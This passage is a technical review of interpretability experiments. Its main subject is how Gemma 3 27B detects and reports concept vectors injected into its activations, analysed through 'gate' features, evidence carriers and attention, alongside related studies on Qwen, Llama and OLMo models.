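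One case tested Qwen2.5-7B on adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. A simple classifier could recover information about the task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it. By the usual standards, these results would be good evidence that the head helps the model select the operation.

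Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into a matching prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But the corresponding score rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head seems to have carried general information about the other prompt rather than the choice of operation.

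None of the attention heads or sets of heads in the study's main comparison transferred a computation cleanly. Some had almost no effect on the other prompt, and others moved the answer no more than the controls did. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and it examined attention heads, not transcoder features.

A failed transfer could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. Quirke checked this with a vector already known to represent a task. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a tiny model trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention did override the instruction, though only one of three training runs produced a state strong enough to test. So the negative results don't rule out a transferable instruction in the larger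 models, which could be outside these heads, or inside them but impossible to move with this method.

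## A worked case of features behind a report of an injected concept

Quirke's attention heads passed the usual ablation tests but did not carry the computation they seemed to select. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found a different mismatch, between DLA and the effect of intervening on features. They ranked transcoder features by their DLA on the difference between the Yes and No logits. Intervening on the 200 features that most strongly promote No had a large effect on the model's answer, while intervening on the 200 that most strongly promote Yes had no measurable effect.

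### The injection task

The experiment measures whether a model can report a change that researchers make to its activations. Jack Lindsey introduced it in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models, and Macar, Yang and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. For each of 500 concepts, they gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at layer 37 on the last token. They then subtracted the average over 100 unrelated words:

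v_bread = x_bread − average of x over the baseline words

To inject the concept in a later run, they added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

x → x + 4 × v_bread

The team chose layer 37 and a strength of 4 because this combination most often produced responses that both reported an injected thought and named it correctly.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The model samples its response at temperature 1, so the same injection can lead to different answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the response and counts a detection only if the response is coherent and affirms noticing an injected thought. The team separately scores whether the response names the concept.

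Across 100 trials per concept, Gemma reported an injection 38.2% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by concept. It was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic at 100%, and zero for 63, including silk.

When the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, the model never reported an injection in trials without one. With some higher numbers it does make false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably leads it to report a thought about apples. In the earlier experiment, Gemma 3 4B made false reports far more often, in almost half of its control trials. The base version of the 27B model, before any chat training, reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in about the same share of trials with an injection.

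### Two ends of one ranking

To find features behind the answer, the team used the wider Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for layers 38 to 61, the 24 layers after the injection. Together they have about 6.3 million features. The team scored each feature at the last token of the prompt:

score = activation × d · (u_Yes − u_No)

This is DLA without the final denominator, which is the same for every feature in a run and so doesn't change their order.

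The paper doesn't specify whether the activation comes from a run with an injection, a control run without one, or the difference between them. The choice could change both ends of the ranking. Scores from injected runs would miss a No feature that the injection switches off completely, and scores from control runs would miss a Yes feature that activates only after an injection. The paper's chart of top features shows how many concepts activate each one, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the activation comes from injected runs.

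The team uses the term "gates" for the 200 features with the most negative scores. The top-ranked gate, feature 9959 in layer 45, is most active around an emphatic "no", in phrases such as "can't say no". A gate in layer 50 responds to the tokens before "no" in set phrases such as "to no avail". Both are most active without an injection, and their activation falls as the team adds or subtracts more of the concept vector, so a plot of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

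In the ablation experiment, the team injected a concept and reset the gates to their activations from a control run. This turns the suppressed gates back on, to test whether the model can still report an injection while they are active. As the team reset more gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, measured over 100 concepts with 10 trials each.

The reverse experiment took runs without an injection and set the gates to their activations from injected runs. The model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Suppressing the gates is therefore enough to produce some reports, and most reports depend on it.

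A third measurement helps rule out general damage. The team started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and checked whether the model could name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered the success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%, a drop of a fifth, while detection fell by three-quarters.

By contrast, resetting the 200 features with the most positive scores to their control values didn't meaningfully change detection, and copying their injected-run activations into normal runs produced almost no reports. Several of these features respond to interjections and emphatic turns in informal text. Those labels seem to fit the task, since Gemma's answer for chocolate began "Oh... oh wow", but as with the 11 features in Gemma 3 4B, a fitting label didn't mean that a feature had a causal role.

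### How much the selection explains

Part of the gate result follows from how the team chose the features. Let C_i and S_i be a gate's activations in the control and injected runs, and a_i its alignment with Yes − No. With the final denominator s held fixed, resetting the gates directly changes the logit difference by

Σ_i (C_i − S_i) × a_i / s

Every a_i is negative because the team selected features with negative scores. If the injection lowered a gate's activation, C_i − S_i is positive, so the term pushes towards No. Resetting these gates must therefore favour No along the direct path, and copying their suppressed activations into a normal run must favour Yes.

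The informative findings are that an injection suppresses features that promote "No", that their combined effect is large, and that later layers leave this effect in place. The selection guarantees none of these. The fall from 39.5% to 10.1% cuts the odds of a report almost sixfold. If every concept had the same detection rate, this would take a shift of about 1.8 logits. The real shift was probably larger, because a shift of that size barely changes detection rates that are near 0% or 100%.

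A stricter control would replace the gates with a single vector that points from Yes to No and has the same total direct effect. If adding this vector lowered detection just as much, the ablation would show only that pushing the model towards No makes it output No. The paper doesn't report this control.

It also doesn't report what the gates do when the model answers unrelated questions. Since they respond to "no" in ordinary text, they may support negative answers in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a related concern from Victor Godet, who found that injections in Mistral-22B raised Yes relative to No by similar amounts for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Gemma's lack of false reports in control trials doesn't rule out this bias, because those trials contain no injection. Godet later found that models could do better than chance on a version of the task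 without a Yes or No answer.

Other evidence for the gates doesn't depend on choosing features that write No. Before looking at features, the team replaced the output of each MLP after the injection with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP, which contains the top gate, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output from an injected run significantly raised detection when the team copied it into a normal run. No MLP stood out in this way in the base model, where the top gate also has a much weaker upside-down V.

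Steering attribution, which multiplies a feature's response to the injection by the answer's response to the feature, also identifies the top gate. In the graph for an injection of "bread", features for food and features unrelated to the concept feed into intermediate features, and many of the paths converge on feature 9959. This second method supports the choice of gate, although it relies on gradients rather than ablation.

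A single gate explains little about which concepts the model reports. Across concepts, the correlation between the top gate's activation and the detection rate is −0.228, so a linear relationship would account for about 5% of the variation. Injecting "monuments" also suppresses this gate, although the model never reported that concept. The drop from 39.5% to 10.1% should therefore be attributed to the set of gates as a whole.

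The null result at the Yes end serves as a control for the gates. It is also evidence against the simple account that the model reports an injection because features for Yes become more active. But the paper doesn't report how much the interventions changed the activations in each set, which limits both uses of the result.

### Why the Yes features might have had no effect

The paper does not test any explanation for the null result, but its methods and other results make some explanations more plausible than others.

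The simplest explanation is that the Yes features had similar activations with and without an injection, so resetting them would change little. The reverse experiment depends on the same difference, so this would explain both null results. However, the paper reports that injections activate the emphatic features in this set, which suggests that some of the changes were larger. Reporting the control and injected activations of all 200 features would largely show whether this explanation is right, and setting the features to zero would test whether the model depends on them at all.

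The effect may also have been too small to see in sampled answers. With 1,000 responses at each step of the ablation, the uncertainty in the difference between two detection rates is about 4 percentage points if the trials are treated as independent. A shift of 0.2 logits would raise a concept's detection rate from 40% to 45%, but it would raise a rate of 2% only to 2.4%. The average change across concepts could therefore be smaller than the sampling uncertainty.

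The reverse experiment is even less sensitive to small effects. If No leads Yes by 6 logits in a normal run, a push of 2 logits towards Yes raises its probability from 0.25% to only 1.8%, so the team would still see almost no reports. Under the same assumption, reaching the 25.1% that the gates produced would take a push of about 5 logits. The null result is therefore good evidence that the Yes features do much less than the gates, but weaker evidence that they do nothing. Measuring the change in the logit difference would show whether they have a small effect or none.

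Another possible explanation is cancellation in later layers. Resetting the Yes features might weaken Yes directly while later components compensate, or the same features might also promote No indirectly. An indirect effect much larger than the direct one doesn't fit the data, because resetting the features would then have raised detection. The two effects would have to stay nearly equal as the team reset more features, which would be a strange coincidence unless later layers systematically erase what these features write. Comparing the direct and total effects would test for erasure.

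Yes − No may also have been the wrong target for this end of the ranking. The three successful responses quoted in the paper begin with "Oh", "Okay" and "I", and the three unsuccessful ones all begin with "No". If most reports don't start with "Yes", features that promote that word may have little influence on whether the model makes a report. In the table's invented example, every answer that doesn't start with "No" counts as a detection.

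| Change to the logits | No | Yes | Oh, Okay or I | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | 35% | 40% |
| Yes falls by 0.7 | 62% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| No rises by 0.7 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 25% |

Both changes lower the logit difference between Yes and No by 0.7, so DLA gives them the same score. Only the change to No affects detection much, because No competes with every kind of positive response. Six quoted answers are too few to establish how the model usually begins its answers, and a Yes feature could also promote "Oh". But the asymmetry in detection would arise even if the two sets of features changed by equal amounts and no later layer compensated for either.

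### Evidence carriers

The gates become less active whether the team adds a concept vector or subtracts it. A feature that reads the vector directly would not behave this way, because if adding the vector lowered the feature's input, subtracting it would raise the input. The team therefore looked for earlier features that each respond to one direction and suppress the gates. With two such features, a gate's activation might be

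gate = 2,000 − 300 × max(0, α) − 300 × max(0, −α)

where α is the injection strength. The gate falls from 2,000 to 800 at a strength of either 4 or −4, which gives the upside-down V.

The model's reports show a similar pattern. The team took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often reported and injected the difference between each pair's vectors in both directions. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs. A model that read a single direction and reported only high values could detect at most one injection per pair.

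Normalisation could produce some of the same pattern. A large injected vector of either sign lengthens the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, including whatever keeps the gates active. This effect probably isn't the main cause, because the base model uses the same kind of normalisation and has a much weaker pattern. Concepts with longer vectors also had slightly lower detection rates, with a rank correlation of −0.15.

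The team calls the earlier features evidence carriers and selected them by four criteria:

1. The feature becomes more active as the injection gets stronger.
2. Its activation correlates with detection.
3. Its activation correlates with naming the concept when the team forces the model to say Yes.
4. Its decoder direction has a negative dot product with the encoder vectors of the top gates, so the feature lowers their input.

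None of these criteria uses a feature's alignment with Yes − No. For example, suppose a carrier has an activation of 500, no alignment with Yes − No, and a dot product of −0.4 with a gate's encoder vector. Its DLA score is zero, like that of feature C in the toy model, but it lowers the gate's input by 200. If each unit of the gate's activation lowers the logit difference by 0.002, the carrier raises the logit difference by 0.4, as long as the gate stays active.

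Hundreds of thousands of features met the criteria, most densely in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and other general markers of informal text. The team reset the carriers to their control values, starting with those that best tracked both injection strength and detection. Detection fell slowly, from 38.6% to 13.8% after about 441,000 had been reset.

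This number makes the mechanism look more spread out than it may be on any one prompt. These transcoders have roughly 100 active features per layer, so only about 2,400 of the 6.3 million features are active on a typical token. Resetting a feature that is inactive in both runs does nothing, so even if an injection activates many more features than usual, the experiment probably changed a few thousand at a time. The decline may be slow partly because the experiment used one ranking for 100 different concepts, and a carrier for geology does little when the concept is bread. Ranking the carriers separately for each concept might give a much steeper curve.

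The team also found that, for six concepts, resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also produced a large increase. Resetting features weakly connected to the gate barely changed its activation, so the increase isn't just due to altering many features at once. Two other gates behaved the same way.

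When the team copied the carriers' activations into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in only about 10.5% of trials, less than half the rate they got by changing the gates themselves. If the carriers were the only cause of gate suppression, copying all of them should have done at least as well. The concept vector may cause the rest of the suppression, since it also reaches the gates through the residual stream and is missing from these runs. Attention layers and the transcoders' reconstruction errors could contribute too.

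The carriers mattered more for naming the concept than the gates did. After a forced Yes, resetting the carriers lowered the model's success at naming the concept from 57.7% to 38.3%. This makes sense if many carriers represent the concept, while the gates mainly affect whether the model reports an injected concept at all.

### What the study shows about attention

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the role of attention remains unclear. Replacing the output of one attention layer at a time had little effect on detection. For the 50 heads with the largest gradient scores, the team also trained a linear classifier before and after each head's output to distinguish concepts the model usually reports from those it usually misses. The classifier's accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points per head.

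The classifier test doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer. A head could help suppress the gates equally for every concept without making the two groups easier to tell apart. The layer ablations are more direct, but they can miss layers that compensate for each other, like the interchangeable features G and H in the earlier example. The paper reports no ablation of several attention layers together.

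Steering attribution gives attention a larger role. It assigns strong positive contributions to the MLPs in layers 38 and 45, to attention in layer 39 for several concepts, and to attention in layer 61, the last layer. These scores are compatible with the ablation results if several layers each contribute a little or can replace one another. But the scores are based on gradients, and the layer totals include reconstruction errors as well as features.

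The injection also changes where the model attends. In a separate test with the injection at layer 41, attention from the last token to the tokens with the injected vector increased with injection strength, while its attention to the marker that begins the text decreased. The trend was similar for the 20 concepts with the highest detection rates and the 20 with the lowest, so it doesn't explain which concepts the model reports. The team averaged the attention over all heads in a layer, which could hide a few heads that do distinguish the two groups.

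The main feature experiments changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. They do not show what the same features do at earlier tokens, where they could alter the keys and values that later heads use. Gradient scores suggest that some of these earlier positions matter. When the team computed the scores over 400 concepts, the tokens that mark a change of speaker had large scores in the middle and late layers.

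The experiments also don't change the features while the model writes its response. In the chocolate example, "Yes" comes several words after "Oh". A Yes feature could be inactive or irrelevant at the end of the prompt but matter just before "Yes". Similarly, some of the 10.1% of reports that remained after the gate ablation could depend on gates at later tokens, which the team didn't reset. Repeating both interventions at every new token would test these possibilities.

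The importance of Yes features may also depend on the state of the model. The team trained a single vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without causing false reports. With the vector added, steering attribution gave the top gate a much smaller role and shifted towards features in layers 58 to 61. For "bread", one path led to a layer-60 feature that responds to tokens before a positive answer. This is only a gradient result, and the paper doesn't say whether the feature was among the 200 Yes features. Still, the finding suggests that the null result may not hold when something else has already suppressed the gates.

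### Later searches and other models

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues looked for a similar gating pattern in attention heads. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report the activation of one of their own neurons on a given token. With ordinary training, the reports followed the neuron's natural values but often failed to follow values the researchers substituted during the run. The models had apparently learned to predict the activation from other clues, which the researchers call causal bypass. Including substituted values in the training fixed much of the problem, but neurons in late layers at early tokens remained difficult.

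The team then ablated attention heads to find those that carry the value to the model's report. For the most important heads, they varied the neuron's activation and measured how much the last token attended to the neuron's token. Some heads attended to it more when the activation was far from normal in either direction, in a U-shaped pattern. These gating heads appeared among the heads that mattered most for natural values, but were significantly more common among those that mattered most for substituted values.

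Tang and colleagues suggest that the circuit for reporting natural activations may include the circuit for detecting anomalies along with other components. In support, ablating the heads that mattered most for natural values also did much of the damage to reports of substituted values, while the reverse effect was weaker. Their result shows that attention heads can change which positions they attend to in response to an unusual activation. It doesn't test the Gemma circuit, because their models had special training, reported a number instead of answering Yes or No, and used attention heads where the Gemma study found MLP features.

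Evidence from other models is mostly about the behaviour rather than the features behind it. Macar, Yang and colleagues found higher detection rates in Qwen3-235B than in Gemma on several versions of the prompt, again without false reports. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell injected trials from control trials first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The team didn't look for gates in either model, and used Gemma for the feature analysis because suitable transcoders were publicly available.

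*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which attention must carry the signal. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before the model answered in the second turn. The injection could then affect the answer only through the keys and values stored from the first turn. The detection rate was 0.3% with the basic prompt and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. In the Gemma experiments, the signal can also reach the last token along the residual stream, so the Qwen result doesn't show how much Gemma relies on attention.

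An informal attempt to reproduce the original Claude result in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct failed. The experimenter injected vectors for "love" and for writing in capital letters, each at five strengths, and found no successful reports in 400 trials and no false reports in 80 control trials. At low strengths the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in repetitive nonsense. Other layers and intermediate strengths gave the same result.

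The test was stricter than Gemma's detection measure, because a response had to report the injection, name the concept correctly and immediately, and remain coherent. The experimenter also ran Llama at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected its response to the injected vectors. The failure is evidence that size and chat training don't guarantee this behaviour, but two concepts are too few to show that Llama can't do it at all, since Gemma never reported 63 of its 500 concepts.
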